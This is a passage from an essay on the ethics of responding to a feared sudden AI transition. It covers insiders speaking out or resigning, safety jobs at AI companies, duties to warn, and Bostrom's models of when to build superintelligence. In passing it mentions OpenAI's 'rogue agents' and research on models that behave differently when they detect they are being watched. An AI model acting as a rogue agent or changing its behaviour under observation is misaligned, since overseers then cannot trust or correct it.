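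Levin also advises people not to rush into having children, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make birth in one's forties about as routine as in one's thirties. If he is wrong, a woman who waits may lose the chance to have a child. IVF with a woman's own eggs still succeeds far less often in her early forties than in her early thirties. Kaufman is less sure that people should wait, and suggests that they might have children either later or earlier than they otherwise would. He would ask himself how much of his wish for a child came from hopes about the distant future, such as grandchildren, and how he would feel if he never became a parent. If the pharmacist wants a child mainly for the years of raising one, a forecast about 2050 should matter less to her than her own age.

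## When speaking out and holding a position conflict

Leaving a job can also be hard to undo. Suppose the maker of the hospital's AI prescribing system offers the pharmacist a part-time post as a safety adviser. She would see error reports from two hundred hospitals instead of one, and could object to a bad update before it reached patients. But she would be less free to advocate, because she would have to sign a confidentiality agreement and might lose the post if she warned other pharmacists about a fault.

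Speaking out and holding a position usually don't conflict. Her hospital has no reason to mind if she writes to a senator about independent testing, and her job makes the letter more persuasive. The two conflict mainly when the people she wants to criticise control the post or can put pressure on whoever does. Employees of AI companies face this conflict most sharply, because they know the most about the systems they fear and earn their living by building them.

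### How a post affects its holder

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that this came from the person responsible for the work. Hardly anyone would notice if the pharmacist published the same estimate.

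Holding a position can also lead someone to stay quiet, even if nobody asks them to. James Thomson, a former White House official, described in 1968 how colleagues with doubts about the Vietnam War let one decision pass to keep their influence over a more important one later. He called this the "effectiveness trap".

An example with invented numbers shows why an insider may keep putting off speaking out. Suppose her quiet influence does 10 units of good a year, and a public warning would do 12 units of good but carry a 30% chance of getting her fired. If she has eight years of influence left, speaking out loses an expected 0.3 × 8 × 10 = 24 units, so she should keep quiet. If she has two years left, the expected loss is 6 units and she should speak. People who expect a transition soon have fewer years of influence to lose, so they should usually be readier to speak out. But if she believes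 her influence in those last two years will be worth 40 units a year, the expected loss is 24 units again, and she has a reason to wait for a moment of greater influence, even though it may never come.

Someone can hold a post and still speak out, as Paul Christiano has. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in autumn 2026 he gave three public lectures arguing that AI companies should probably slow down now. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he speaks only for himself and says the odds of an AI takeover are roughly even if companies build AI as fast as they can. But few employees have his reputation or could find other work as easily.

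Money gives insiders another reason for caution. According to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each when the company went public in November. Outside critics share some of this interest. Redwood Research, which took part in the inquiry into OpenAI's rogue agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

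Holding a post may also change what a person believes. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate a settlement over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same documents and were offered a reward for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the documents, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Knowing their side had apparently biased how they read the evidence, even though they stood to gain from being accurate. The pharmacist could therefore write down what she thinks of the prescribing system before she accepts the company's offer, and reread it after a year.

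Speaking out can help or hurt a career. Daniel Kokotajlo's public forecasts helped him get a job at OpenAI. But in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dugan repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. An OpenAI executive told New York City lawmakers that she did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns.

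### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work. Managers pay more attention to a critic who might leave than to one who plainly never will. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

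Unlike a shopper who switches supermarkets because she dislikes the bread, an AI researcher who quits her company still has to live with what it builds. Hirschman saw that people in this position may stay in an organisation they disapprove of, and that the more harm it could do, the more convinced they become that they must stay to prevent something worse. Leaving makes sense for them if they can fight more effectively from outside. He also described, drawing on Thomson, how the Johnson administration contained dissent over Vietnam by treating dissenters as official devil's advocates, who could object freely because everyone expected their objections and discounted them.

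The direct effect of a resignation depends on who resigns. Losing a researcher who makes models more capable slows the company somewhat, while losing a safety researcher may make it less safe, so her public warning has to do enough good to make up for that. People who leave can also start a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and critics now accuse both companies of racing.

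### Three protests by AI company staff

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human level. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he stood to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox reported the terms in May. Within about a week, OpenAI said that it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he had been unaware of the clause and was embarrassed by it.

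The link between protest and result is unusually clear here, since OpenAI withdrew the terms that critics had just exposed. Other departing staff and Vox's reporting contributed to that result, as well as Kokotajlo. In June he and twelve others published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raised safety concerns and to set up an anonymous way to report them (New York Post, 2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers gave few details of what was wrong, which is a natural result of the confidentiality agreements they were protesting. Some places have since passed whistleblower laws for AI, but many people worked for those, and nobody has shown how much the letter contributed.

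The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 kept their jobs. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 1,134 signers at launch came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers, so a junior researcher at Anthropic risked very little by joining her chief executive. The request was also mild, since the signers asked only for the means to slow down later if necessary.

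They addressed the government because speaking out inside a single company can't solve the problem they face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, yet each gains by racing whatever the others do. Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that unless people lay the groundwork for cooperation in advance, it will be too late when they need it.

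OpenAI endorsed the aim and said the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Altman also said on a podcast that this might be necessary, but he was responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted a week before the letter appeared. The attack may well explain both the letter and his change of tone. In October, the federal government had still largely refrained from regulating AI, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

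Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent about three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

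Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before he left, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered a move to safety work. He also consulted Kokotajlo, who had left his own job two years earlier. Kokotajlo told him that leaving was right, which helped in a small way to shape his decision.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found no sign of urgency among the Republican leaders, and the House had only four more days in session before the election. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In October, the speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify while the council considered new AI bills. He probably would not have been invited if he had been an unknown researcher.

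The heads of rival AI companies also agreed within days that it was time to slow down. Coxon may have hastened this, but they were already moving towards it. Amodei had signed the July letter, and Altman had talked about pacing. Coxon's fame also does not show what a typical resignation achieves. Joe Benton, who had been on the same school mathematics team, left Anthropic's safety group in late August and received far less attention. Coxon had help from AI safety researchers who quickly spread his message, and he spoke after a summer of alarming incidents.

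| | Kokotajlo, 2024 | Letter signers, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirschman's terms | Exit, then voice | Voice without exit | Voice inside, then exit with public voice |
| What it cost | His job, and for a time the likely loss of his shares | Little that outsiders can see | His job and unvested Anthropic shares |
| Clearest result | OpenAI withdrew its terms | OpenAI endorsed the aim | Huge public attention and a request to testify |
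| What nobody has shown | That OpenAI's models became safer | That the government built the tools | That AI development slowed because of him |

Kokotajlo's protest had the clearest result, perhaps because the company could meet the demand in a week without giving up much. None of the three cases shows that one person can slow AI development by leaving or staying.

### Taking a safety job at an AI company

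People who share Coxon's fears disagree about whether anyone should take a safety job at one of these companies. Supporters point out that some of the work can hardly be done elsewhere. The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents had six days on its premises, whereas an employee may study an unreleased model every day and object before its release. Critics reply that outsiders are freer to publish findings that embarrass the company. They are, but they also need someone inside to argue for letting them in.

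The critics' most serious charge is that safety research can speed up the race. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare them. The technique was meant to help make AI do what people want, but it also helped make ChatGPT possible. Christiano argued in 2023 that it had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, partly because others would have developed something similar. His reply is fair for one technique but less convincing for a whole industry of safety teams whose work makes products more reliable and easier to sell. A newcomer can reduce the problem by choosing work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched.

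Supporters also say that if a careful person turns the job down, a less careful one will take it. Critics can use the same reasoning to argue that accepting achieves little. If the next candidate would do the job 90% as well, the first adds only 10% of the value of their work by accepting. Safety researchers are probably harder to replace than this, because METR could not find enough staff for its projects. But this shortage also means that an AI company may be taking them from organisations that need them more.

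Another objection is that a respected safety team reassures regulators and new recruits without changing what the company does. Coxon believes that AI companies pay "lip service" to slowing down because they fear a mass departure of staff. If he is right, employees are being placated, but they also have bargaining power, which they would have to use together and before AI can do their research. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon, on leaving, urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions".

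NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon said at Stanford in November that he was not convinced he would have had less impact by staying and doing safety research. He did not rule out going back. But ten days later he told AFP that there was probably not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. Even if he is right that time is too short for research, an insider who can delay a dangerous release may be very valuable.

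The case for such a job is strongest when the employee can publish her findings, does little to make the systems more powerful, and can afford to leave. It might still be wrong to take part. She should decide before she starts what would make her resign, and tell a friend, because each later compromise will seem small. The pharmacist could apply the same test to the prescribing company's offer. She could insist on the right to report faults to regulators, refuse payment in shares, and read the terms for leaving before she signs. Her seven months of savings would also help, because the company would have reason to believe that she might quit.

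### When an advocate's life seems to contradict the warning

In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether people take advice less seriously when the adviser doesn't follow it. In two online surveys, Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. The researcher's own energy use varied between accounts. When it was high, participants found the researcher less credible and were less inclined to cut their own energy use.

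Most listeners can't check climate science for themselves, so they look for signs that the speaker believes it, such as a personal sacrifice, even though the researcher's flights and heating bills have no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Even fewer people can check a claim about superintelligence. The surveys measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The advice also concerned personal habits, whereas AI advocates mostly want new laws. In 2019, the same three researchers found that a communicator's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the climate policies he or she recommended, though much less if the communicator had since cut that footprint.

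Coxon's case is similar. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford why he still held OpenAI shares, Coxon agreed they were "blood money" but said he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The 2019 result suggests that this promise could repair some of the damage, but nobody has measured its effect, and people may be less impressed because he made it after being mocked.

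The shares made him look like a hypocrite, but they gave little reason to doubt his warning. OpenAI would probably be worth less if governments slowed AI down, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. A sceptic could still suspect that he, like the executives, was advertising AI's power. Listeners need to ask which outcome would make the speaker richer, as well as whether the speaker lives up to the message.

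An employee who wants every AI company to slow down can work at one without contradicting herself, if she believes that rivals would simply overtake a company that stopped alone. Her audience may not accept this reasoning, so she should disclose her employer and her shares before someone else does. But disclosure only partly solves the problem. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Selling the shares would reduce her conflict of interest more than disclosing them.

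Savings raise fewer difficulties. The pharmacist can say there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still save for a pension without contradicting herself. Her colleagues would have reason to doubt her sincerity if she told them everyone will be dead by 2030 and then asked about her pension. Soares's decision to stop saving fits his much gloomier forecast and may make him more believable. She would be foolish to stop saving just to seem sincere, since she can show that she takes the risk seriously by giving up a few evenings to rehearse the hospital's paper system.

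## What a person who foresees the change owes to others

Rehearsing a paper system takes evenings that the pharmacist could spend with her family. If she expects people to ignore her, she may wonder why they have any claim on those evenings. The argument for keeping them runs as follows:

1. Warning people about a sudden AI transition will change nothing.
2. Nobody has a duty to do what will change nothing.
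3. Therefore, someone who foresees the transition has no duty to warn anyone and may look after herself.

The phrase "change nothing" could mean that the outcome will be the same whatever anybody does. The second premise is then plausible, but she would have to know that the future is settled. The phrase could also mean that the outcome depends on what many people do, and that one more warning is very unlikely to change it. The first premise is then often true, but it doesn't follow that she has no reason to act.

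### Small contributions

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't affect how many chickens farms raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1/25 chance of adding 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one. Similarly, if a hospital committee reviews a problem once it has received 25 reports, the pharmacist's report probably won't trigger the review, but on average it adds 1/25 of a review.

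An average can mislead someone who knows more about her own case. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) describes the philosopher Mark Budolfson's objection that, because of how supply chains work, the chance of triggering extra production may be so small that the shopper's enjoyment of the meat outweighs it. Similarly, a letter to a senator who has promised to oppose every AI law is worth much less than the average letter. Kagan's argument gives the pharmacist a reason to choose her audience carefully, but it doesn't make every warning worthwhile.

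The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks an act can help even if there is no trigger. In her main example, taken from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. One pint gives each man about a drop more, too little to feel. According to Asker, Nefsky holds that a pint could still help if the men might go thirsty partly because too few people gave, and might also get relief partly because enough did. Nefsky (2023) calls such cases "open" in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. If a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart anyway, the case is "closed" and the pint is superfluous.

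Nefsky doesn't think joining in is valuable for its own sake. In another of her examples, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter, which would not buy another bar. Signing a petition after the vote cannot help either. So the second premise is right about acts that cannot help, but wrong if it also covers acts that are unlikely to settle the matter alone.

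That still leaves open how strong the reason is. Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by Nefsky's own standards, partly because the reason it gives is too weak in some of the cases it should cover. This seems a fair worry for someone with ten free hours a week. The pharmacist can know that a conversation could help without knowing whether it matters more than an evening with her family.

For the argument to hold, she would have to show that AI is a closed case. Perhaps it is, if companies are certain to build superintelligence and nobody can influence how it behaves. But this is a forecast about politics as well as technology, and political forecasts can fail badly, as East Germans found in 1989. If she is 90% sure that warnings are useless, she should still give some weight to the other 10%. Suppose a paper backup would save two lives in a long outage, the chance of such an outage is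 5%, and her request has a 10% chance of being the reason the hospital is ready. The request then saves 0.01 lives on average, which justifies spending a few evenings on it but not a career.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises justify. Even if nobody in Washington will listen and warning the public is futile, the pharmacist could still do some good by teaching a nurse to dispense from paper or checking on an elderly neighbour during a power cut.

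### The duty to warn

American courts have had to decide when one person must warn another. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, even though therapists often predict violence wrongly. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy must warn the patient or her doctor if it knows she is allergic to the drug it is about to supply, but it did not require pharmacies to warn every customer about every side effect.

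In both cases, someone had special knowledge of a serious danger to a particular person and could easily pass it on. A general warning about AI has few of these features, since most American adults have already heard that it might be dangerous. The pharmacist's duty is much stronger when she knows something that others don't, for example that nobody on the night shift has ever filled a prescription without the computer.

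How confident the pharmacist must be depends on what she is asking people to do. If a nurse spends two hours learning the paper system, and this would save him 40 hours of trouble in a long outage, the training is worthwhile if the chance of a long outage is above 5%. The pharmacist can therefore have a duty to mention a danger she thinks is unlikely, though she would have to say that she thinks so. She would need a higher probability to ask for a larger sacrifice.

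She should first tell the people who depend on her and those with the authority to fix the problem. For the paper backup, that means the pharmacy staff, the medical director and the emergency planner. If they refuse to act and patients are in serious danger, she may have to go to a regulator. She doesn't have to personally warn every stranger who might be affected by AI, just as a doctor doesn't have to personally warn every smoker in the country.

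She has done enough for now once someone who can act understands the danger and the evidence for it, and has had a chance to ask questions. Repeating herself every week would probably make her easier to ignore. She should raise the danger again if she learns something important or a new director takes over.

A person may do enough and still feel that they should have done more. Bob Ebeling, an engineer who had joined Boisjoly in opposing the *Challenger* launch, told the American broadcaster NPR thirty years later that he still blamed himself. Yet he had warned the people making the decision. Perhaps he could have done more, but his feeling of guilt is poor evidence that he had a duty to.

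### How much a parent must give

A ward clerk at the same hospital is raising two children alone. He has four free hours a week and $9,000 in savings, enough for about three months' expenses. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a sudden AI transition within five years. How much of his time and money does he owe to other people?

Peter Singer gave the most demanding answer in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. He drew from this the general principle that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He held that neither distance nor the presence of others who do nothing reduces the duty.

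On this principle, the clerk should keep giving until he would lose something about as important as the harm he prevents. He must feed and house his children, but three months of savings may be less important than a stranger's life. If he took Singer seriously, he might well send the money to a malaria charity rather than spend it on AI. The best malaria charities can probably save a life for several thousand dollars, while nobody knows what the same sum would achieve in AI advocacy. Singer also offered a weaker version of the principle, under which people may stop before they give up anything morally significant, so the clerk could probably keep his savings.

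Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person need not sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part, because people who contribute should not also have to cover for those who don't. Suppose useful preparation for AI would take a billion hours a year in the United States, and 250 million adults shared it equally. Each would owe four hours a year. The clerk might owe less, because he has so little free time, and he could meet his obligation in a morning.

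Murphy's view protects conscientious people from limitless demands, but it is hard to accept in emergencies. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, it seems monstrous for the clerk to save one and leave because he has done his half. The same problem could arise at the hospital if he were the only person who knew where the paper forms were. Equal shares make more sense for work that almost anyone could do.

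In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argues that people may give their own interests extra weight. Suppose an evening of campaigning would reduce the clerk's well-being by one unit and increase other people's by three. If he may count his own interests five times as heavily as theirs, he can stay at home. If campaigning would increase their well-being by twenty units, he has to go. Scheffler doesn't say exactly what the multiplier should be, so two people who accept his view could still disagree about whether the clerk may stay at home.

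All three views require the clerk to send the email telling the night manager where the forms are, since it takes him almost no effort. They differ on whether he must give most of his free time and savings. Scheffler's view seems the most plausible here because it lets the clerk have a life of his own and still requires more of him when a great deal depends on him. But it treats caring for his children as something he may do, when he also owes it to them. He can reasonably keep the $9,000, because his children would depend on it if he lost his job. An hour of his time each month would be a reasonable contribution, and he should spend it on something his colleagues are unlikely to do without him.

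### Profiting from the change

The clerk might put $3,000 of his savings into AI shares, reasoning that they will probably rise if AI takes his job. This is a kind of insurance against a harm he didn't cause, and there is little wrong with that. If he buys the shares from another investor, the company gets none of his money. Buying newly issued shares is harder to defend because it helps pay for the change he fears.

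A richer person might say that she is investing in AI so that she can fund the response to it. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran formally analyzes this kind of strategy, which she calls "mission hedging", in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019). A foundation that fights pollution might buy shares in a polluter, because the shares will be worth most when pollution is worst and the foundation most needs money. Investors usually diversify to avoid depending on one company, but here the dependence is useful.

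Suppose a fund has $100, and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Cash stays at $100, while AI shares end up worth $160 if progress is fast and $40 if it is slow, so both are worth $100 on average. But if a dollar does three units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, the shares do 260 units of good on average and the cash only 200.

The result reverses if the money comes too late to help. If fast progress means a dollar does only half a unit of good, the shares do 60 units of good on average and the cash does 75. A sudden AI transition could leave no time to spend the gains, or governments could seize the companies. Someone who believes the best chance to influence AI is now should give the money away now.

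Roth Tran herself told the American Economic Association that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". It suits a foundation that works on one problem better than a university with broad aims, and she does not oppose divestment in general. An individual has an extra problem, because she could decide to keep the money once she is rich. She would have a better defence if she put the shares irrevocably in a charitable fund. As an advocate, she would also have to disclose the shares.

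### Helping to build what one fears

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who is offered a job researching chemical weapons. George objects to the work, but someone with fewer scruples will take the job if he refuses, so his refusal won't reduce the harm. Many people still think he has a reason to say no. Nefsky uses the case to separate the question of how small contributions can prevent a harm from the question of whether a person should avoid being a cause of a harm that nobody can now prevent.

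The second question matters to an engineer who expects AI companies to build superintelligence whether or not he joins them. He might say that he isn't responsible because the outcome would be the same without him. Katz rejects similar reasoning about shoppers, arguing that each purchase contributes causally to the wrong behind a product, even if so many people buy it that no single purchase makes a difference. Tiefensee, in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, also denies that an act escapes moral judgement merely because enough other people did the same.

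But some contributions are more serious than others. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), judge complicity partly by how bad the wrong is, how much the person contributed, and whether he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. By these standards, an engineer who makes a dangerous model more capable is far more complicit than a payroll clerk at the same company, and the pharmacist who pays for a chatbot is hardly complicit. Researchers who take safety jobs don't share the purpose of racing, though their work may still help the company race.

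People should also be consistent about how much difference they think one person can make. Someone who skips every campaign because one person can't make a difference, but takes a well-paid job at an AI company because he thinks his presence will make it safer, is probably choosing whichever belief suits him. He could be right about both, since an insider may have more influence than a single campaigner, but he should be able to name the company decisions he expects to affect.

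### When delay costs lives

Some people think campaigning to slow AI down is itself harmful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

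A better comparison is between building it now and building it later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's first model of this choice, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the model recommends no delay. The formula gives these results:

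| Risk of catastrophe today | Safety work removes 2% of the risk a year | Removes 10% a year | Removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting helps little if safety research is very slow, and it need not last long if the research is very fast. Bostrom's later models allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. In them, he also assumes that researchers will learn most once they can study the finished system. He therefore tends to favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

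The results depend heavily on which people the model includes. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now, so the loss of all future generations does not count as a harm in itself. If he included them, a long delay that made extinction less likely could easily be worthwhile. The simplest model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Suppose a technology would certainly kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each. The total would be 4,200 years, compared with 4,000 if nobody used it, so the model ranks using it higher, though most people would consider that an atrocity.

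The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year to match an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. A one-year pause would therefore involve about a third as many deaths as the model implies, so a much smaller gain in safety could justify it.

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's models, older people generally have more to gain from speed because they have less time to wait, but Bostrom accepts that they may disagree if they think the technology is more dangerous. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

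Bostrom's list of ways a campaign could backfire may matter more to an advocate than the models do. People could ignore calls for a pause, see no catastrophe, and stop trusting those who warned them. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept one later. Development could move to military projects or less careful countries, or some campaigners could turn violent. He also allows that a failed campaign could do some good, such as by attracting money for safety research.

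None of this shows that the pharmacist should stay silent, but it does mean that she can't treat delay as harmless, especially when she talks to patients who may die waiting for a cure. If she counts the small chance that her campaigning prevents a catastrophe, she must also count the small chance that it delays treatments. Asking for independent testing, or for the means to pause before release, is easier to justify than asking for a permanent ban. Someone who thinks the risk is very high, and that safety research can reduce it only slowly, could still reasonably ask for a long delay.

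### What she owes her listeners

When the pharmacist asks people to act on her forecast, she should tell them how likely she thinks it is, why she thinks so, and the best reason to doubt it. She should also say what she is doing herself, since colleagues will judge her forecast partly by how she lives.

Frightening people about a real danger isn't manipulative, but inventing a deadline is, and so is knowingly repeating a false statistic because it persuades people. A useful test is whether an advocate's approach would still work if the listener knew exactly what she was doing. She passes if she talks to a nurse about jobs because she thinks jobs are at risk, even if she worries more about extinction. Getting the nurse to sign a petition by hiding that it calls for a ban on advanced AI would fail the test.

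Some listeners may take her more seriously than she expects. In 2011 the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 on advertisements to warn people. Another follower told NPR that she and her husband had budgeted to have nothing left on that date. The evidence for rapid AI progress is much better than the evidence for Camping's prophecy, but a family that had spent its savings would be hurt just as badly if the date were wrong.

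Suppose a woman thinks a sudden AI transition has a 30% chance of happening, and a 19-year-old pharmacy student asks her whether to leave university. If AI makes his degree worthless, leaving early might save him $60,000 in fees and lost wages. If it doesn't, leaving might cost him $200,000 in future earnings. He should leave only if 60*p* > 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that AI makes the degree worthless, so he would need to be at least 77% sure that it will. At 30%, she should not advise him to drop out. She could suggest that he learn to check AI systems while he finishes his degree, or that he ask whether the university would hold his place for a year.

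The more people she reaches, the less she can check how they respond. If 10,000 people read her article and one in a thousand cashes in a pension because of it, ten households have taken a serious risk on her word. She can't prevent every misunderstanding, but she can say that her forecast isn't a reason to empty a pension or leave a course. If she later decides that the transition is further off than she thought, she should publish the correction where the article appeared and personally tell the student.

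## How to weigh time, odds and leverage

After the pharmacist has warned the people she ought to warn, she still has to decide how to spend most of her ten hours a week. Advocacy does a little good straight away, while training does none at first but may do more later. The better choice depends on how much time she has before the transition, which she doesn't know.

### The basic comparison

She can start by listing a few scenarios that differ in how long her window of influence stays open. For each scenario she estimates its probability (*p*), the chance that an action pays off before the window closes (*c*), and her leverage (*L*), here meaning the good the action would do if it paid off in time. She multiplies the three numbers and adds up the results:

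value of an action = *p*₁*c*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*c*₃*L*₃ + …

In an invented example, advocacy produces one unit of good a year, starting now. Training produces nothing for two years and then two units a year. If the window stays open for one, five or fifteen years, advocacy produces 1, 5 or 15 units in total, and training produces 0, 6 or 26. Suppose for now that she is certain to finish whatever she starts.

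| Odds of a 1-, 5- and 15-year window | Leverage in the 1-year window | Advocacy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 40%, 35% | As above | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | As above | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | Tripled | 4.6 | 3.8 |

With the first set of odds, advocacy is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 15 = 7.5 units, and training is worth 0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 26 = 11.5. Training is worth more mainly because of the fifteen-year window, which contributes 9.1 of its 11.5 units. Long windows tend to make up most of a sum like this because people can do more good in them.

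With the second set, both totals fall because she expects to have less time. Training's total falls further because training now has a 70% chance of producing nothing, but it is still slightly higher than advocacy's. One year of advocacy achieves so little in this example that the 30% chance of a longer window matters more. So even someone who is fairly confident that time is short can have a reason to train.

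The result changes if help is worth three times as much in the one-year window, perhaps because so few other people are ready. Advocacy gains 1.4 units, while training gains nothing because it provides no help in that window. With the second set of odds, advocacy comes out ahead once the multiplier exceeds about 1.9. With the first set, the multiplier would have to exceed 17. Working out how much extra leverage they would have in a short window therefore matters mostly for people who already expect one.

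Her reliability matters too. If she has only an 80% chance of finishing the training, its value under the second set of odds drops from 3.8 to about 3.0, below advocacy's 3.2. The example also gives both actions the same window, but real windows usually differ, so she should estimate each one separately.

### What is best done early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risks, such as human extinction, does the most good. His reason for waiting is that people see distant risks less clearly than near ones. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that another kind mattered more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She could have chosen better by waiting until the danger was closer.

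Some work is nevertheless worth more if people do it early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody notices soon. A skill learned at 25 gives more years of use than one learned at 45. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of later work, until the movement had reached everyone who was easily interested. Some projects also benefit from an early start because their stages must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

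He thought it plausible that specific research could be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it too soon, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the specific research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or persuade academics to take it seriously.

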